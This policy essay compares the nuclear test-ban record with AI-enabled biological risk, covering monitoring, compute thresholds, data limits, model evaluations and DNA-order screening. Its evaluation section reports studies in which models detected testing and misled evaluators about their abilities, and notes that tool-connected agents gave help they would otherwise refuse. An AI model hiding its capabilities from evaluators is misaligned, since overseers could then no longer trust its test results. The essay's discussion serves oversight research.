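The nuclear record supports checks on physical materials and on what an AI system can do more than it supports fixed limits on computing power. It gives little reason to think the danger remaining after such checks would be small, because a biological experiment costs far less than a nuclear test, and someone who wants to cause harm can accept failures that no nuclear state would.

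### How far does the comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear weapons for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that much of the work on it happens outside governments, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where two technologies differ, because it can help us learn which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI.

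That defence is reasonable, but it would justify almost any analogy, so each difference needs to be weighed separately. Hatz sorts the literature into four groups, none of which concerns replacing tests with simulation. The judgements in the table's last column are therefore inferences from the nuclear record, not findings from the works she reviewed.

| | Nuclear weapons without tests | Biology with AI | Does the nuclear record reassure? |
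|---|---|---|---|
| Prior data | More than 2,000 tests, with detailed records kept secret | Large public databases, but few recorded failures | Only a little, because newcomers can get much of the data |
| Theory | Good equations with some gaps | No equations for a whole cell | Partly, because predictions still need checking |
| Cost of an experiment | A national budget and a test site | Often within reach of a small laboratory | No |
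| Confidence the user needs | Very high | High for a medicine, perhaps low for an attacker | No |
| Physical materials | Scarce and guarded | Mostly ordinary, though suppliers can check some orders | Only where suppliers do check |
| Visibility to outsiders | Monitors can detect all but small full tests | Dangerous work can look like ordinary work | No |

The US Energy Department concluded in 1998 that a fast computer would help a country with good test data much more than a country with none. Chan and colleagues describe a similar pattern for people who use AI in biology. Someone with basic university training may gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Lone actors mainly get information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use that help. States probably gain least relative to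 what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more because they have their own specialists, laboratories and data.

The comparison breaks down over who has the data, because nuclear test records are secret and anyone can download a great deal of biology.

The costs differ just as much. The US testing budget for 1985 was $548 million, while the Cambridge trial cost about $12,400 per beginner. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that cost alone would stop few people with modest funds.

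The easier experiments are to run, the less danger AI adds by replacing them. This is reassuring, but it is an inference that nobody has measured. Simulation was so valuable to France after 1996 because France had given up nuclear testing. A biologist can usually repeat an experiment next week, so an AI prediction saves her some trials but seldom tells her something she could not have found out otherwise. However, easier experiments also make the danger greater without AI.

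The nuclear record is least reassuring about how much confidence an attacker would need. Nuclear states wanted to be almost certain that their weapons worked, and much of the effort in stockpile stewardship went into that last degree of certainty. An attacker might accept a small chance of success and would not need to convince anyone beforehand that the weapon would work. The difficulty of certifying a modern warhead without tests is therefore weak evidence that a crude biological attack would be difficult.

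Some obstacles remain even when the standard is low. Someone who cannot tell a success from a failure cannot correct mistakes, and even well-funded states that had written designs took years to build their first weapons. This evidence about practical skill probably applies to biology better than anything in the record about simulation codes or computers.

### What outsiders can see

A full nuclear test sends shock waves through the ground that instruments on other continents can record. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty, says its network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Its data can also help refute false alarms. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, rejected social media claims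 that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 had been secret tests.

A dispute about China in 2026 showed the limits of this monitoring. On 6 February, DiNanno of the State Department told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. China's ambassador denied the accusation, citing a statement Floyd made the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged explosion (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

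Eleven days later, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day in question (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could assess their cause with confidence from that data alone.

Independent analysts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with features that an explosion could produce, but said that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in images of the test site. The treaty provides further ways to resolve such a dispute, but states can use them only once it is in force. Atwood and Winkie reported that the United States is seeking reciprocal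 visits with China. Such visits might fill part of that gap.

The United States is also trying to improve its instruments. In the Nevada experiment of September 2026, scientists recorded the chemical explosion with seismometers, infrasound sensors and other equipment. NNSA will use the data to validate the models it uses to interpret faint signals. Detection therefore depends on data from real explosions, much as weapons codes do. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two experts at a Livermore research centre wrote that records of past explosions at a known test site may let monitors recognise much smaller ones there.

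A simulation produces no signal of this kind. Outsiders may be able to see that a large computing centre exists, but not what it is calculating. American officials who visited exported computers in the 1990s had trouble telling this even from inside the building. Biological experiments are nearly as hard to observe from a distance, because a laboratory doing dangerous work uses much of the same equipment as one making vaccines.

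A company that hosts an AI model can see much more, since it can record what each customer asks, which governments and the public cannot do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

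That arrangement would be more like JASON's reviews of American warheads than like the test-ban network. Invited reviewers can learn far more than a distant seismometer can record, but the network can monitor a country without its permission.

### Should the law use computing thresholds?

Under a computing threshold, legal duties apply to any AI model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate a model's total before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Small companies and most university researchers stay below the threshold. Several works in Hatz's review borrow from nuclear non-proliferation and treat advanced chips like fissile material, as an essential input that governments can control.

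The table compares the main thresholds with Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. The figure for Evo 2 is an estimate from a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six operations by the model's 40 billion weights and by the roughly nine trillion letters of DNA it was trained on.

| Training operations | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
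| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, and the general threshold in President Biden's executive order of 2023 |
| 10²⁵ | The European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 |
| About 2 × 10²⁴ | Evo 2 |
| 10²³ | The 2023 order's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which its developer must assess and reduce. California requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which contained the only threshold in the table that Evo 2 would have crossed. A specialised biological model can matter more for biosecurity than a much larger chatbot.

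The main objection is that the number of training operations is a poor guide to a model's ability. This objection grew stronger in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, which would probably affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

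Officials in the 1990s had to keep raising their limit on computer exports as ordinary chips got faster. They would have to keep lowering a limit on the operations used to train AI, because training methods are getting more efficient and a fixed limit would miss a growing number of capable models. Suppose the operations needed to reach a given ability fall to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years, and after that even a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it. Meanwhile, faster chips would bring more companies and universities over the lower threshold, including many whose models posed no danger.

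Some people think the disclosure also weakens plans for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that McCandlish spoke of most models, so Anthropic's most capable ones may still have used more. The worry is sound as a forecast, but the disclosure does not show that small clusters are already enough.

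Such agreements would also face political obstacles. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals are likewise unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

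AI companies are also looking for measures that track ability more closely. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's figures. He pointed out that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Like MTOPS, loss is fairly easy to measure but reflects only part of what a user could do.

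The history suggests using a computing threshold to choose which models to examine closely, but never as evidence that a model below it is safe. Regulators would also need to review the threshold on a fixed schedule instead of waiting until a new product is about to cross it, as they did in the 1990s.

### Can restricting data work?

Weapons programmes gained more from test data than from computers. This is the best historical argument for restricting the most important biological data, and it is strongest for new measurements that are expensive to repeat.

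Historians of the early nuclear years are less encouraging about secrecy. Ord, in another work that Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project. He argues that even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, rival AI programmes would learn the key ideas and stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Ord's argument applies better to ideas, which a spy can memorise, than to large sets of measurements. But the employee who copied weapons codes at Los Alamos had permission to use them, and Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass the checks that stop others.

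The main objection is still that most biological data is already public. Leaving sensitive data out of training has also not fully worked, either for Evo 2 or for other models. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which researchers recovered hazardous knowledge from a protein model whose makers had removed sensitive data from its training set.

Where data can no longer be withdrawn, developers can still restrict what their models will answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) proposes sorting biological questions into three groups. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions to test whether models answer and refuse the right ones.

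| Number of questions | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | Almost nobody |
| 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The harmless questions are there because a model that refuses too much hinders legitimate scientists. Marshall and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Keeping the forbidden category narrow should reduce these mistaken refusals, much as a weapons laboratory works better when officials classify only what needs to be secret.

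This kind of restriction works only if most developers adopt it, because people can take their questions to a more permissive model. It also requires the developer to keep control of the model. In late 2026, developers still largely decide for themselves which data to leave out and which questions to refuse. The proposal to grade new biological data by risk would need government action.

### Evaluating models before release

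A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so it addresses the danger more directly than a count of operations does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. These developers tie test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

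This resembles the annual assessment of American warheads. But the laboratory directors want evidence that a weapon works, while AI evaluators usually hope to find that a model cannot do something. That is much harder to establish. One success is enough to prove an ability, but a model may fail a hundred times only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools.

Rising scores have made the problem worse. For a while, developers could point to low scores on hard tests as evidence that a model was not yet dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that by early 2026 such tests could no longer reliably set an upper limit on what a model can do. A high score removes this easily obtained evidence of safety, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous in a laboratory.

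A model's test scores can overstate or understate its abilities. Chan and colleagues note that a model may have seen similar questions in training, or may solve a problem about genetic sequences from a superficial clue such as their length. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which some models' performance fell by as much as 65 per cent when the questions were reworded. They also describe a few studies, mostly in artificial settings, in which models identified that they were being tested and misled evaluators about their abilities. Evaluators cannot learn how to handle this from the nuclear record, because warheads cannot detect an inspection.

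Evaluators also need to test the whole system that people will use. A model connected to databases, software and laboratory equipment can do more than the same model alone, and Chan and colleagues report that it can even give help it would otherwise refuse. In one set of biology tests, every AI agent beat the median human expert at tasks that included programming laboratory robots. The researchers then ran scripts from one older OpenAI model on a real robot in three experiments, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Nuclear designers likewise valued full tests because parts that work separately can behave differently together.

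Evaluators can come much closer to a full test in cybersecurity than in biology. They can build a test network from the same operating systems and programs that companies use, so an AI agent that breaks into it has shown a skill that may work on real computers. They can also reset the network and repeat the trial easily. The skill may still fail against a real company, since a test network may lack the staff and alarms that protect one. In biology, a protein design remains a prediction until someone makes the protein. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest in fields where computers can verify the results. By the same reasoning, a high score for hacking should alarm evaluators more than an equally high score on biology questions.

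Most leading developers now evaluate their models for biological risk, but each uses its own categories. According to Marshall and colleagues, as of mid-2026 Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but added safeguards as a precaution. A reader cannot tell from these labels which model would help an attacker most.

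The law leaves much of the judgement to the companies. The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and describe how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

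Marshall and colleagues argue that trials with people are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model itself. The nuclear laboratories faced a comparable problem when they could no longer run full tests, so they checked their substitute methods against old test results. AI evaluators could similarly check tests of the model against occasional laboratory trials. They could also adopt the American practice of having a rival laboratory review the work. Both suggestions are inferences from the nuclear record, and review by rivals would require competing companies to trust each other with sensitive results. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, discussed by Hatz, found that countries needed more trust to share complex safety technology because explaining it could reveal secrets.

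### Checks where digital work becomes physical

A biological design cannot do anything until someone makes it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point between design on a computer and physical work. These checks apply whichever AI model produced the design, even if the model was stolen or anyone can download its weights.

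Nuclear history supports this approach more strongly than the other three. In Fetter's view, scarce weapons-grade material still held many countries back after computers and basic knowledge had spread. This suggests that physical checks in biology may keep working after limits on computing and data have weakened.

But DNA is much harder to control than plutonium. It is cheap, and the great majority of its users are honest. Some laboratories now make DNA on their own machines, so an outside company may never see the sequence. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening and user checks into those machines.

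Screening software has its own weaknesses, because much of it looks for resemblance to known hazards. Researchers showed that it did not reliably detect some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised methods detected many more of these proteins. Chan and colleagues expect the software will need further improvement as design tools advance, and recommend that it assess what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles.

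False alarms limit how strict the software can be. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, of which ten deserve investigation. If its software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, staff will have to examine about 1,009 alarms, of which only one in 112 will be genuine. At two hours each, that is roughly a year's work for one person, which a company of that size could afford. If the software wrongly flagged 10 per cent, the company would need about ten people, and its customers would start to complain about delays.

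DNA companies also have to judge by themselves whether a customer is telling the truth, even though they gain from each sale. Silicon Graphics was in much the same position when it sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory. Congress responded to such sales with a ten-day government review. It would make sense for a public body to help DNA companies with doubtful orders too, as long as it answered quickly.

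A 2024 American policy made federal research money conditional on buying DNA from companies that screen their orders, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. In 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that screening still varied substantially between companies, and called for a common definition of which sequences are dangerous. Without one, companies that screen carefully may lose impatient customers to those that don't.

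Cloud laboratories are another place for checks, because their operators see the instructions and materials, and often the results. Chan and colleagues recommend that automated laboratories verify their users, require human approval before potentially dangerous steps, limit what an AI agent can do alone, and keep full records. These are recommendations, and an operator that ignored them could attract customers that other laboratories had turned away.

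A skilled scientist with her own laboratory would never encounter these checks, but she also has the least need for a cloud laboratory's robots. A beginner with good advice from an AI model still lacks hands-on skill, which a cloud laboratory can supply for a fee. If tacit knowledge is as important a barrier as the nuclear record suggests, the operators of these laboratories will increasingly decide who gets past it.
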